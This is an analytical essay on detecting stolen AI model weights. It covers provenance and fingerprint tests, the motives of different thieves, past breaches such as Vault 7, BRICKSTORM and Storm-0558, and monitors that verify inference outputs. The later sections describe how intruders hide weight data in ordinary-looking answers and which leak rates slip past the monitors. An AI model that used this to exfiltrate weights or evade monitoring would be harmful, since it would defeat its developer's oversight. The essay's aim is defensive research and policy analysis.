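*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found further problems. The test usually missed quantization in smaller models, and two services running the same model can produce quite different answers because they use different software. *DiFR* (2025) describes a successor that takes one answer per question from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answer ranks where it should among the copy's probabilities. It still tests for the same model, and it requires a trusted copy.

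*Provenance tests* are a better fit because they check whether one model was derived from another. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and record how often the two choose the same next token. They then compare the suspect with several unrelated control models in the same way. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, the test reports a match. An outsider can run this test without the developer's help if both models accept queries.

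The choice of controls matters because similar training data can make separately trained models behave more like each other than like their own descendants, as Kuditipudi and colleagues found. Distillation can also make models with unrelated weights give similar answers.

*Fingerprint questions* are chosen because the original model answers them in an unusual way. To build a test called *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) started with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and kept 40 that the original model consistently got wrong in a way that an unrelated model did not. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer, which is why teachers who suspect cheating look for identical errors.

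In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated model matched the parent on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. With 40 randomly picked questions, the difference was smaller: the fine-tuned model matched on 32 and the unrelated model on 21.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data. A model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a suspect model predicts the developer's later training examples better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from the developer's model. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern, and the investigator can calculate the false alarm rate exactly. But the method needs a record of the training data and its order, which outsiders rarely have for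 a private model.

| Test | Needed from the original | Needed from the suspect | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality (Gao and colleagues) | Answers | Answers | About 10 answers to each of 25 prompts; detected a typical altered model 77% of the time, with 5% false alarms |
| Comparison with control models (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers | Answers | Over 600 models; 80–90% sensitivity; 90–95% of reported matches correct |
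| Fingerprint questions (Zhang and colleagues) | Probabilities of each possible answer | Answers | 40 questions, each with the options in four orders; 770 pairs; 87.8% sensitivity with 1% false alarms |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Training data in order | Probabilities of given texts, or estimates of them | Over 40 fine-tuned models; p-value of about 1 in 100 million or less for all but six |

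These results come from different sets of models, and performance can vary a lot between sets. When Zhang and colleagues ran the control-model test on their own 770 pairs, it detected only 19 percent of the related pairs at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Three other older methods detected between 7 and 19 percent.

Much of that gap arose because many of the originals received plain text while the suspects received chat-style prompts. When every model received plain text, the best older method reached 82 percent and Stemma 90 percent. An investigator who doesn't know how a service formats its users' prompts should expect results closer to those in the harder setting, where the formats differed.

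The models in these trials were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters in the Stemma trial and at most 4 billion in the control-model trial. Nobody has shown that the same error rates hold for the much larger models that a state would want to steal.

### Why most matches may be false

When stolen copies are rare, most of the models a test flags can be false alarms, even if the test's false alarm rate is low. Suppose an investigator checks 200 suspect models, one of which is a stolen copy, using a test with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate, which is close to what Stemma reports. On average, the test would wrongly flag about two models, and it would have a 90 percent chance of flagging the stolen copy.

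On average, the test finds 0.9 true matches. It also produces 199 × 0.01, or about 2, false ones. The probability that any given match is correct is therefore

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 1.99} \approx 0.31$$

In other words, about two matches in three would point to an innocent developer.

The same test looks far better in a research trial, because researchers include many related pairs. In the Stemma trial, 98 of the 770 pairs were related, so with 87.8 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false alarm rate, about 93 percent of the matches would be correct. The 90 to 95 percent that Nikolić and colleagues report also depends on how many of their pairs were related, so an investigator can't assume it holds in a search for one stolen model.

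A broader search produces more false matches. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, checking them all would produce around 29,000 false matches.

A first match is a reason to run a second test. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model that matched on both would be the stolen copy about 98 percent of the time. Two tests that both rely on a model's answers probably share some mistakes, so the real figure would be lower.

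Comparing weights is a much better second test because its false alarm rate can be close to zero, but it requires the suspect model's weight file. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for an accusation and recommend also checking development records and licenses.

### Altered copies and hidden copies

Further training and deliberate alteration weaken many of these markers. Some changes to a weight file defeat the basic version of Zhu and colleagues' test without affecting the model's answers. The researchers therefore built a second version, which still identified every related pair they tried, even after they retrained individual layers from scratch. The second version lacks the first's mathematical guarantee, but it worked much as it should on 141 unrelated pairs.

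Tests on a model's answers are easier to disrupt than tests on its weights. Nikolić and colleagues expect their answer test to miss heavily retrained models, and neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested against someone trying to avoid detection, as a thief who expects an investigation might. A failure to find a match is therefore weaker evidence than a match from a good weight test.

All these methods also need a model to examine, or at least something it has produced. One version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' test works on text alone. It needs several hundred thousand tokens, or only a few hundred if the developer repeats the last part of its training run several times with the data in a different order. Someone also has to find the text and suspect where it came from. If a thief keeps the model and everything it writes inside a closed facility, outsiders have nothing to test.

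## Which thieves publish and which keep quiet

Whether outsiders ever see a stolen copy depends largely on what the thief wants. LLaMA and miqu became public because the people who leaked them wanted others to have the files. A thief could instead sell the weights, run them privately or keep them in reserve. Publishing rules out most of these alternatives, since nobody will pay for a file that anyone can download.

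### Enthusiasts and activists

Hobbyists and activists usually steal weights to publish them. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, says the least capable attackers usually want money or do it "for the lols". Activists may also believe that models should be open to everyone. Few such people could do much with a frontier model in private, because running one takes far more hardware than a hobbyist owns.

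They are also the thieves least likely to reach weights that a developer guards closely. Nevo noted that neither Meta nor Mistral had treated its leaked model as critical to protect. In the short blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers a break-in by activists very unlikely unless AI makes attacking much easier than defending.

An employee with an activist's views doesn't need to break in. Nevo gave the example of a developer that lets 50 people read the weights and is 98 percent sure of each one. If they act independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is

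$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

so the chance of at least one theft is about 64 percent. The 98 percent is only an illustration, and not every dishonest employee would publish the file.

### Criminal groups

Criminals want money, which is hard to get from stolen weights. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay $100 million or more for them, but doubts they are worth that much when free models are only a few months behind. A seller would also have trouble proving that the file is real. Sample answers prove little if the model is on sale to the public, because the seller could have got them from the developer's own service. A buyer who receives the whole file to test it no longer needs to pay.

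Stealing access to a model is easier than stealing its weights. In "LLMjacking", criminals take the digital keys a company uses to reach a paid AI service, then resell the access. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's security business Mandiant has seen cases of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a day. The victim pays for the computing, whereas someone who steals weights has to find the chips to run them. The October break-ins at Fireworks partly fit this pattern, since Greig reports that the thieves took "secrets", credentials that let people and programs log in.

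A group that got hold of weights might threaten to publish them unless the developer paid. Outsiders would probably see nothing while the two sides negotiated. If the group looked for buyers instead, it would have to advertise, and people who monitor criminal markets might notice.

A failed sale can also end in publication. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released samples of stolen hacking tools and offered the rest to the highest bidder, according to Symantec's *Buckeye*. The group later published more of them, ending with a large cache in April 2017. It is unclear whether the group ever wanted the money.

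### Commercial rivals

A rival company would want to use the weights. Stealing them avoids the cost of training, but every answer still takes chips and electricity. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights while a model is running, therefore goes too far when it warns that a competitor could serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost" and wipe out the owner's advantage. Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could undercut OpenAI with a stolen model, because it lacks the data centers.

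A careful rival that stole a model's weights would study the model privately or use it to train one of its own. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, calls this "take and transfer". The rival would avoid publishing the weights because that would give every other competitor the same advantage, and would avoid selling the model's answers openly because the original developer could then test them for a match.

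The rival could then sell or even publish the new model under its own name. If the rival had trained it from scratch, a comparison of weights would find no match, and similar answers couldn't show whether the rival had stolen the weights or only distilled the developer's public service.

### Why a capable state would stay silent

An intelligence service doesn't need customers or an audience, and publishing a stolen model would make it available to everyone, including the state's rivals, ending any lead gained from the theft. Publication could also cause a diplomatic crisis if others worked out who was responsible.

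Publishing the weights would also alert the developer. Once the developer recognized its model, perhaps by a planted watermark, it would tighten security, and the thief might not get another chance to steal from it. Banerjee raises this possibility but wouldn't be surprised if a state got many chances, because security is hard.

A thief who publishes could lose more by losing access to the developer's systems than by losing exclusive use of the weights. The developer can't take back the copy, but it can stop the thief from copying the next model. If models go out of date within months, continued access may be worth more than any single file, and this reason to keep quiet gets stronger the faster weights lose value.

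The intruder's methods are valuable too. Once investigators know about a theft, they look for how the thief got in. If they find a previously unknown software flaw, the software's maker can fix it for everyone, and the state can no longer use it against other targets.

All this assumes that the owner won't discover the theft on its own and that states keep such material to themselves. No state theft of weights has been confirmed, so neither assumption can be checked directly, but thefts of other material provide some evidence.

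### Vault 7: a year without noticing

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, a collection it called "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), which Senator Ron Wyden's office later posted in redacted form, concluded that a CIA employee had taken the data in spring 2016. The agency had been unaware for about a year of what the task force called the largest data loss in its history.

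The network that held the tools did not monitor what users did and lacked a robust server log. Staff shared administrator passwords, and nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives. As a result, the task force could say only that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. It called its account of the theft's scope and timing "educated assumptions".

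The task force wrote that if the employee had stolen the data for a hostile state that didn't publish it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's other systems of this type.

That is the agency's own judgment about a badly monitored network. A developer that records every access to its weights would have a better chance of noticing a theft. Still, Vault 7 shows that an organization with expert staff and strong reasons to protect its secrets can miss a very large theft until someone publishes the stolen material. It doesn't show how a state would have behaved, since this thief's material went to a publisher.

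Even after WikiLeaks published, the CIA was unsure what else it had. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its collection. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that the collection did not include the "Gold" folder of finished tools, because the folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older material when Gold held newer versions that were easier to use. The folder's size may have helped protect it, but a 70-billion-parameter model would fit within even the low estimate of the amount stolen, 180 gigabytes.

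### Buckeye and the Shadow Brokers

The hacking group Buckeye, also known as APT3, provides better evidence of what states do with such material. *UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019), an analysis for the security company Check Point, reports that earlier researchers had linked the group to China's Ministry of State Security.

On 31 March 2016 Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong using a version of DoublePulsar, a hidden entry point for controlling a computer. DoublePulsar came from the Equation Group, a team of hackers linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The Shadow Brokers published DoublePulsar more than a year later, in April 2017. Symantec revealed Buckeye's earlier use of it only in 2019.

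Buckeye used the tool and kept quiet about it, which fits the argument for silence. Lechtik and Grossman found DoublePulsar's code wrapped in layers of encryption and inferred that the group wanted to hide the code's American origin. Symantec thought the original developers might have added some of the disguise, in which case it is weaker evidence of Buckeye's intentions.

The attacks also show how secrecy can keep a flaw usable for longer. Buckeye's software relied on two Windows flaws, both unknown to Microsoft in 2016. Equation Group tools also used one of them. Microsoft fixed that flaw in March 2017, after this use became known and a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tools. Microsoft didn't fix the other flaw, which Buckeye had apparently found itself, until March 2019.

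However, Buckeye may never have stolen anything from the NSA. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools after recording an Equation Group attack, and considered a theft or a rogue insider less likely. Lechtik and Grossman found more evidence that the tools were rebuilt. Buckeye's version contained fixed values in places where the values normally change with each connection, as if someone had copied them from recorded traffic. Buckeye had also found a second flaw on its own, which it wouldn't have needed if it had the complete NSA tool.

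Outsiders can't capture model weights this way. A hacking tool has to reach the victim's computer to work, so an alert victim can keep a copy. When someone uses an AI service, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only the answers. Buckeye's attacks therefore resemble distillation more than weight theft. They show how a state-linked group treated a valuable secret, but not how long a theft from the NSA's own systems would have gone unnoticed.

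The group also used the tools on other people's networks, where a security company could find them. A state could avoid this exposure by running a stolen model entirely on its own machines.

### Equifax: data that never went on sale

The 2017 theft from the credit agency Equifax is another example of a suspected state thief keeping its material private. Tom's Guide's *Equifax data breach was China's doing, according to the US government* reports that intruders had access from May through July and took information that put half the US population at risk of identity theft. Criminals would normally sell such data, but none of the eight experts CNBC asked had seen it on any of the hundreds of underground sites that trade in stolen information. According to PYMNTS, its absence led investigators to suspect spies.

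The US government later charged four members of China's military with the theft. MIT Technology Review's *The US says the Chinese military hacked Equifax. Here's how* reports that Attorney General William Barr suggested the data could help China develop AI tools or choose intelligence targets. The charges are only accusations, but they fit what the experts suspected.

Because Equifax had already disclosed the theft, the data's absence from the market helped outsiders narrow down who had it. If Equifax had never noticed the theft, outsiders would have learned nothing from that absence.

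### When a state's secret might come out

States sometimes publish what they steal. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with stealing Democratic Party emails and releasing them during the 2016 election. A state might publish weights to damage an American company or embarrass the US government, and it could attribute the leak to an invented activist. Publishing makes most sense for a state with too few chips to benefit from the model itself, because it has no lead to lose and making the model free to everyone would still hurt the model's owner. A state that uses a stolen model might publish it later, once it has something better.

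Stolen goods can also spread beyond the original thief. Buckeye seemed to stop operating in mid-2017, and the United States charged three alleged members that November, but someone kept using its version of the Equation Group tools until at least September 2018. Symantec suggested that Buckeye might have passed the tools to an associated group, though it couldn't rule out that Buckeye was still active. Weights could spread the same way through contractors, military units or allied governments, and each new holder might be less careful than the last.

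Nevo's calculation about trusted employees applies to the thief's staff too. If 50 people at an intelligence agency could copy the stolen file, and each was 98 percent reliable, the agency would also face a 64 percent chance that someone would take it. At 99.9 percent reliability, the chance falls to about 5 percent. An agency can reduce this risk by letting most of its staff query the model without giving them access to the file.

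People who know about a theft can also defect or become informants. They would probably talk to a foreign intelligence service first, and that service might keep the news secret to protect its source. The service would then know about the theft, but journalists, customers and most regulators would not.

States don't always try their hardest to hide. Nevo said that for routine state operations, such as stealing commercial secrets, "it's not that terrible if they get caught". The developer is more likely to find a careless intruder, but carelessness doesn't give the state a reason to publish the weights, so the public may still have to wait for the developer to disclose what it found.

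### Would a state want the weights?

All this matters less if capable states don't think weights are worth stealing. One reason for doubt is that they lose value quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what would happen if developers stopped spending more computing power on training and spent it on running models instead. The value of a stolen model would then be the cost of training an equally good one, which the essay estimates falls by a factor of about four each year. If training first cost $C$, the saving after $t$ years is

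$$V(t) = \frac{C}{4^{t}}$$

For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, the saving would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two. After about 18 months it would drop below $10 million, RAND's rough upper limit for the budget of a standard operation by a leading state. The formula leaves out the salaries and failed experiments that a thief also avoids paying for. It also assumes the state could buy the chips to train its own model. If export controls prevent that, a stolen model is worth more than the formula suggests.

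The thief also has to pay to run the model. The essay argues that running it on the scale of today's leading services would cost far more than training it did. That is a serious obstacle for a state that wants to supply its whole economy, but much less of one for an intelligence agency. At RAND's 2024 figure of half a cent per thousand tokens, an agency could process a billion tokens for $5,000. Even if newer models needed 100 times as much computing per token, the cost would be $500,000, which is small compared with the budget of the theft.

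States have cheaper alternatives to stealing weights. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. Open-weight models are free to download, and The Cipher Brief notes that China's military already uses American ones. A state that broke into a developer might also prefer to take research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some training methods are more valuable than any one set of weights because they can improve every later model.

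None of these alternatives gives a state the best available model in complete privacy. If a military asks a commercial service to look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, the developer can read the question, refuse it and report it. An open-weight model avoids that problem but is less capable. A distilled model can also run in private, but it may not match the original, and the developer may notice the queries used to produce it. A state that steals the weights can run the original model at full ability in secret and remove its safeguards.

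The value of that combination depends on the task. A few months' lead may matter little for translating intercepted messages but a great deal in cyberattacks, where a slightly better model might find a flaw that others miss. Demand for military AI certainly exists. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models to power military AI* (2026) covers one claim of such demand, but also suggests that distillation already meets part of it.

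Unreleased models are the most tempting targets, because nobody can distill a model that isn't available to the public. They may also be well ahead of anything on sale. The Cipher Brief argues that they could help China carry out cyberattacks and speed up its AI research. Banerjee imagines a private model that makes AI research five times faster, and thinks a thief could use it to overtake rivals. To get the full benefit, the thief would need enough chips to run many copies of the model and test the ideas they generate, so computing power would limit its use for research more than its use for espionage.

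A capable state probably has little reason to steal a model that a free one will soon match. It has much more reason to steal an unreleased model, especially one good at cyberattacks or AI research, and to keep quiet afterwards so that it can steal the next one too. Such a theft would also be the hardest for outsiders to recognize, because they would have no public version to compare with a suspect model and might not know that the original existed.

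## What traces a quiet theft leaves and who can see them

A thief who never publishes the weights still has to reach the file, copy it and move the copy out of the developer's systems. Each step can leave a record. Most of these records are on computers that belong to the developer, its suppliers or the thief, so a regulator or journalist usually learns of them only when someone with access discloses them.

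### Where the traces are

| Trace | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Whether outsiders hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's access logs | The developer and investigators it hires | Often 30 to 90 days, unless the developer keeps logs longer | Only if the developer discloses what it found |
| Developer's outgoing traffic | The developer | As above | As above |
| Cloud provider's records | The provider; the developer sees what its contract includes | 30 days is common | Rarely, since the provider normally tells only its customer |
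| Network provider's records | The provider, and police with legal authority | Varies | Rarely |
| Intruder's servers | The intruder, the company renting them out, and police who seize them | Until the intruder wipes or abandons them | Sometimes, through security companies or court cases |
| Intelligence services' files | The service and the officials it briefs | Possibly decades | Only if a government decides to publish |

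Access logs are the most direct evidence, because they can record which account opened the weight file and when. They help less if the intruder logs in with an employee's password, since the entry then looks like ordinary work. Logs also cover only the routes to the file that someone thought to monitor. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intruders who copied entire virtual servers (simulated computers that share a physical machine) through the software that manages them. The intruders never switched the copies on, so the security tools installed on them never ran. The management software did log the copying, but only someone who checked that log would have seen it. An organization with poor logs may never work out what it lost, as the CIA found after the Vault 7 leak.

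If a developer rents computers from a cloud company, that company has a separate set of records, which an intruder in the developer's accounts may be unable to erase. Both the cloud company and the network provider can see how much data leaves and where it goes first. Encryption usually hides the contents, so neither can easily tell a weight file from a backup.

Stolen data rarely goes straight to the thief's own computers. The intruders in Yoder and colleagues' investigations hid behind commercial privacy services and probably also a network of hacked home and small-office routers. They used different control addresses for each victim, so a company that discovered them couldn't just give others a list of addresses to search for.

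Police can sometimes seize one of these servers. After intruders broke into US State Department email in 2023, the department analyzed a seized server and found one more compromised account, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

An intelligence service that has broken into the thief's network could see the weights arrive. Nobody else outside the developer is likely to get better evidence, but publishing it could reveal how the service got in. Governments do sometimes make accusations publicly. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, as described in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). That case was probably easier to make in public because the developers had their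 own records of the distillation, so no spying was needed.

### Why size and speed matter

How much a stolen terabyte stands out depends on which machine sends it. Some network devices should contact the internet only to download updates and report crashes to their manufacturer, and Yoder and colleagues advise treating any other established connection from them as very suspicious. But a popular AI service might send its customers a terabyte of text every day. Stealing a terabyte of weights through the same channel over 30 days would add about 3 percent to the traffic, which normal daily variation could easily hide.

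*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three speeds of theft. A very fast theft ends before anyone can react, for example when the intruder controls 10,000 servers and each sends a ten-thousandth of the file. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the developer's security staff time to step in. If a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it is complete.

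Limits on outgoing data and alarms for large transfers push a careful thief to copy the weights slowly. The thief then has to stay hidden for the whole transfer, and if they are caught halfway through, they have only half a file, which won't run as a working model. If the developer replaces the model on that server in the meantime, the thief may have to start again.

The weights also lose value during the transfer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that training costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a thief who needs 200 days to transfer the file would save less than half as much in training costs as one who got it on the first day. This matters less to a thief who wants the model for espionage.

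### Checking the model's answers

A developer can block most connections from the machines that hold its weights, but not the answers its customers pay for. Rinberg and colleagues consider an intruder who controls one of these machines and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Their defense checks whether the model would have given those answers.

It relies on the fact that a language model's random choices are repeatable. The computer generates them from a starting number called a seed, and the same model with the same prompt and seed will nearly always choose the same tokens. The check has three steps:

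1. The developer logs each prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample from the log and recalculates the answers with a clean copy of the model.
3. The server flags any token that the model would have been very unlikely to choose with that seed.

Recalculating an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the server can check all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. The developer also doesn't need to check every answer. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them.

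Untampered answers don't always match exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. The check has to tolerate these differences, and an intruder can use that tolerance to hide data. If the check would accept $k$ different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most $\log_2 k$ bits of hidden data, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. Adding this up over many answers gives an upper limit on how much data could escape, however clever the intruder is.

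For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers put the ceiling below 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. The time needed to steal the weights is

$$T = \frac{\text{size of the weights}}{\text{daily traffic} \times \text{share that can escape}}$$

For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1 terabyte a day, $T$ is one day without the check. The check limits what a thief can take to 5 gigabytes a day, which raises $T$ to 200 days.

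The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which almost certainly means 1,000 gigabytes, although "Gb" normally stands for gigabits. The paper's results, about 1 day for the theft without the check and more than 200 with it, are correct only for gigabytes, and another of its calculations also uses a terabyte of text a day. If the unit were gigabits, the traffic would be 125 gigabytes a day and the theft would take 8 days without the check and 1,600 with it, which is still a 200-fold slowdown.

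The 200-day estimate also depends on the thief taking the full terabyte. If the weights use 16 bits each, a thief who first quantizes them to 4 bits has a quarter as much to move and needs 50 days.

The abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. The charts show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably intended.

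Both figures are rates per token. In a 500-token answer, a rate of 1 percent would produce five false flags on average, while 0.01 percent would produce one in every 20 answers. Even at the lower rate, a developer that checked a billion tokens a day would get 100,000 false flags, so a single flagged token can't be grounds for an investigation. Rinberg and colleagues leave the developer to decide how to combine flags and when to act on them.

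### Adding up weak evidence

A follow-up from October 2026 offers a way to combine them. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, keep a running score for the evidence against a server. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. $\lambda$ controls how strongly each answer counts, and the monitor sets it using only earlier answers.

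Suppose 10 percent of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch and $\lambda$ is 2. An answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 2.8, and a clean answer multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If an intruder's activity raises the share of answers with mismatches to half, a typical pair of answers, one with a mismatch and one clean, multiplies the score by 2.24, and the score passes 200 after roughly 14 answers.

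The researchers set the alarm to go off when the score reaches 200. A score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever getting that high. They allow another 1 in 200 chance that they estimated $q$ too low, so the chance of even one false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most 1 percent. This is a much more useful guarantee than a false-alarm rate per token. In practice the monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch.

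They tested the monitor on four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using simulated streams of 250 answers. It detected every stream from an intruder who didn't know the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. For comparison, they tried a rule that raises the alarm at the first token in Rinberg and colleagues' most serious category. That rule flagged 98 to 100 percent of honest streams and missed every attack by the intruder without the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using their categories this way, but the result shows why counting single tokens isn't enough.

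An intruder who knows the seeds is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every stream that leaked about 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest answers from that setup vary more, which makes a leak harder to distinguish. If a service sent out a terabyte of text a day, at about 4 bytes per token, a leak of 0.030 bits per token would take nearly three years to carry a terabyte of weights, or about nine months if the weights were quantized to a quarter of the size. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such slow leaks could still carry small secrets, such as a password.

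The 1 percent limit also holds only while customers' prompts, the model and the software stay much as they were when the developer measured $q$. The developer may need to measure $q$ again after a software update or when a new group of customers joins.

An outsider can't use either method without the developer's cooperation, because both need the weights, a complete log of the answers and the seed used to generate each one. Both also depend on the developer to keep the intruder out of the log and the checking server. Neither method covers weights that leave by another route, such as a stolen backup or an employee's laptop.

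### How victims find out

In 52 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victims found the first evidence themselves, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Another organization told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in 14 percent.

Attackers who announce themselves usually do so to demand money. They announced themselves in 44 percent of ransomware cases, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files until it pays. A thief who wants to keep a stolen model secret would never announce the theft. Among intrusions that attackers did not announce, victims found about 60 percent themselves and learned of the rest from someone else.

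That is a large share for outside parties, but they tend to detect intrusions later. Intrusions had lasted a median of 25 days when an outside party alerted the victim and nine days when the victim found them, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026).

The median dwell time was 14 days overall. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The espionage figure is the better guide to how long a state could steal weights unnoticed, but it may be far too low, because the data include only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. If half of all espionage intrusions are never discovered, the median for the other half would still be 122 days, but victims would have discovered only a quarter of all the intrusions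 by then.

For the same reason, the 52 percent doesn't measure a developer's chance of noticing a theft. It is a share of discovered intrusions, and calculating that chance would require the total number of intrusions, which nobody knows.

The public may not know about a theft even when the victim does. Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign that became public in January 2010, hit Google and more than two dozen other companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google was the only one that confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China.

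### BRICKSTORM: 393 days on average

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer, that suspected Chinese hackers installed at American law firms, software providers and other technology companies. In the cases Mandiant investigated from March 2025, the intruders had gone undetected for an average of 393 days. They favored network devices that can't run standard security software and that many companies forget to monitor. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that these devices have little storage, so investigators often find few traces on them.

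In several cases, the intruders logged in to a company's internal code repository with valid accounts and downloaded source code. An AI developer's weights would be a similar target, although there is no mention of them in the published cases.

Many victims had already deleted the logs from when the intruders arrived, so investigators often couldn't tell how they had got in. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard time to keep logs. A company that kept logs for that long and found the intruders on day 393 could read back only to day 303. If the intruders had copied a weight file in the second month, the log of it would have been deleted months before the company found them.

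In several cases the intruders had also removed BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only by searching old backups. In another, after the victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a new copy set to stay silent until a date months away. Mandiant reports that other advanced intruders wipe logs, so some victims can't establish what was taken and assume the worst.

Slowing a theft to 200 days, as in Rinberg and colleagues' example, gives a developer more time to notice it. But intruders as skilled as those who stayed an average of 393 days, nearly twice as long, might still finish.

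Mandiant and Google published the intruders' methods and a free tool for finding BRICKSTORM, and they briefed governments. But they withheld the victims' names, and many victims didn't yet know they had been breached, according to CyberScoop's *Brickstorm malware powering ‘next-level’ Chinese cyberespionage campaign*. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant expected some companies to discover that the intruders had broken in and already left. A regulator who read this would know that someone was secretly copying technology companies' code, but not whether any particular AI developer was among the victims.

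### The Microsoft key that a customer noticed

In 2023 a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior US officials. Someone who has such a key can issue login passes that the company's systems accept as genuine. Because of a separate flaw, this key worked for essentially any account on Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. The group got into accounts at 22 organizations and more than 500 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

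The theft closely resembles a theft of weights. The group copied a valuable secret from Microsoft, the original stayed where it was, and the company didn't notice.

The State Department noticed because it had paid for a more expensive license that included a log of every time someone opened a mailbox item. Customers without that license didn't have the log. The department's security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to search the log for odd patterns. They saw the first anomalies on 15 June 2023, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. Its earlier alerts had been false alarms, and this activity could have been innocent too, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

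Microsoft took another ten days to work out that the intruders were using its own key. It then listed 46 hypotheses about how they had got it, including theft by an insider and the use of a quantum computer.

In September 2023 Microsoft published its explanation, *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*. A system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory that mistakenly contained the key. Staff moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the intruders probably took it using an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs to confirm this because it hadn't kept them long enough.

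In March 2024 Microsoft corrected this explanation, saying it had never found a snapshot containing the key, though it still thought the key had left its secure systems through some operational error. It had admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board four months earlier that the post was inaccurate. The board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, and that it was still unclear whether the group had taken others. The date of the first email break-in is also uncertain, because the relevant logs went back only 30 days.

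If the group did take the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. The State Department could detect the theft only because the group was using the key on the department's own mailboxes. A thief can run a stolen model in a closed facility without touching any customer's account, so an AI developer's customers have much less chance than Microsoft's of noticing a theft afterwards. But the developer has a better chance than Microsoft of catching the copy on its way out, because a weight file can fill a terabyte, whereas a signing key fits in a few kilobytes.

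## Looking for a stolen model in use

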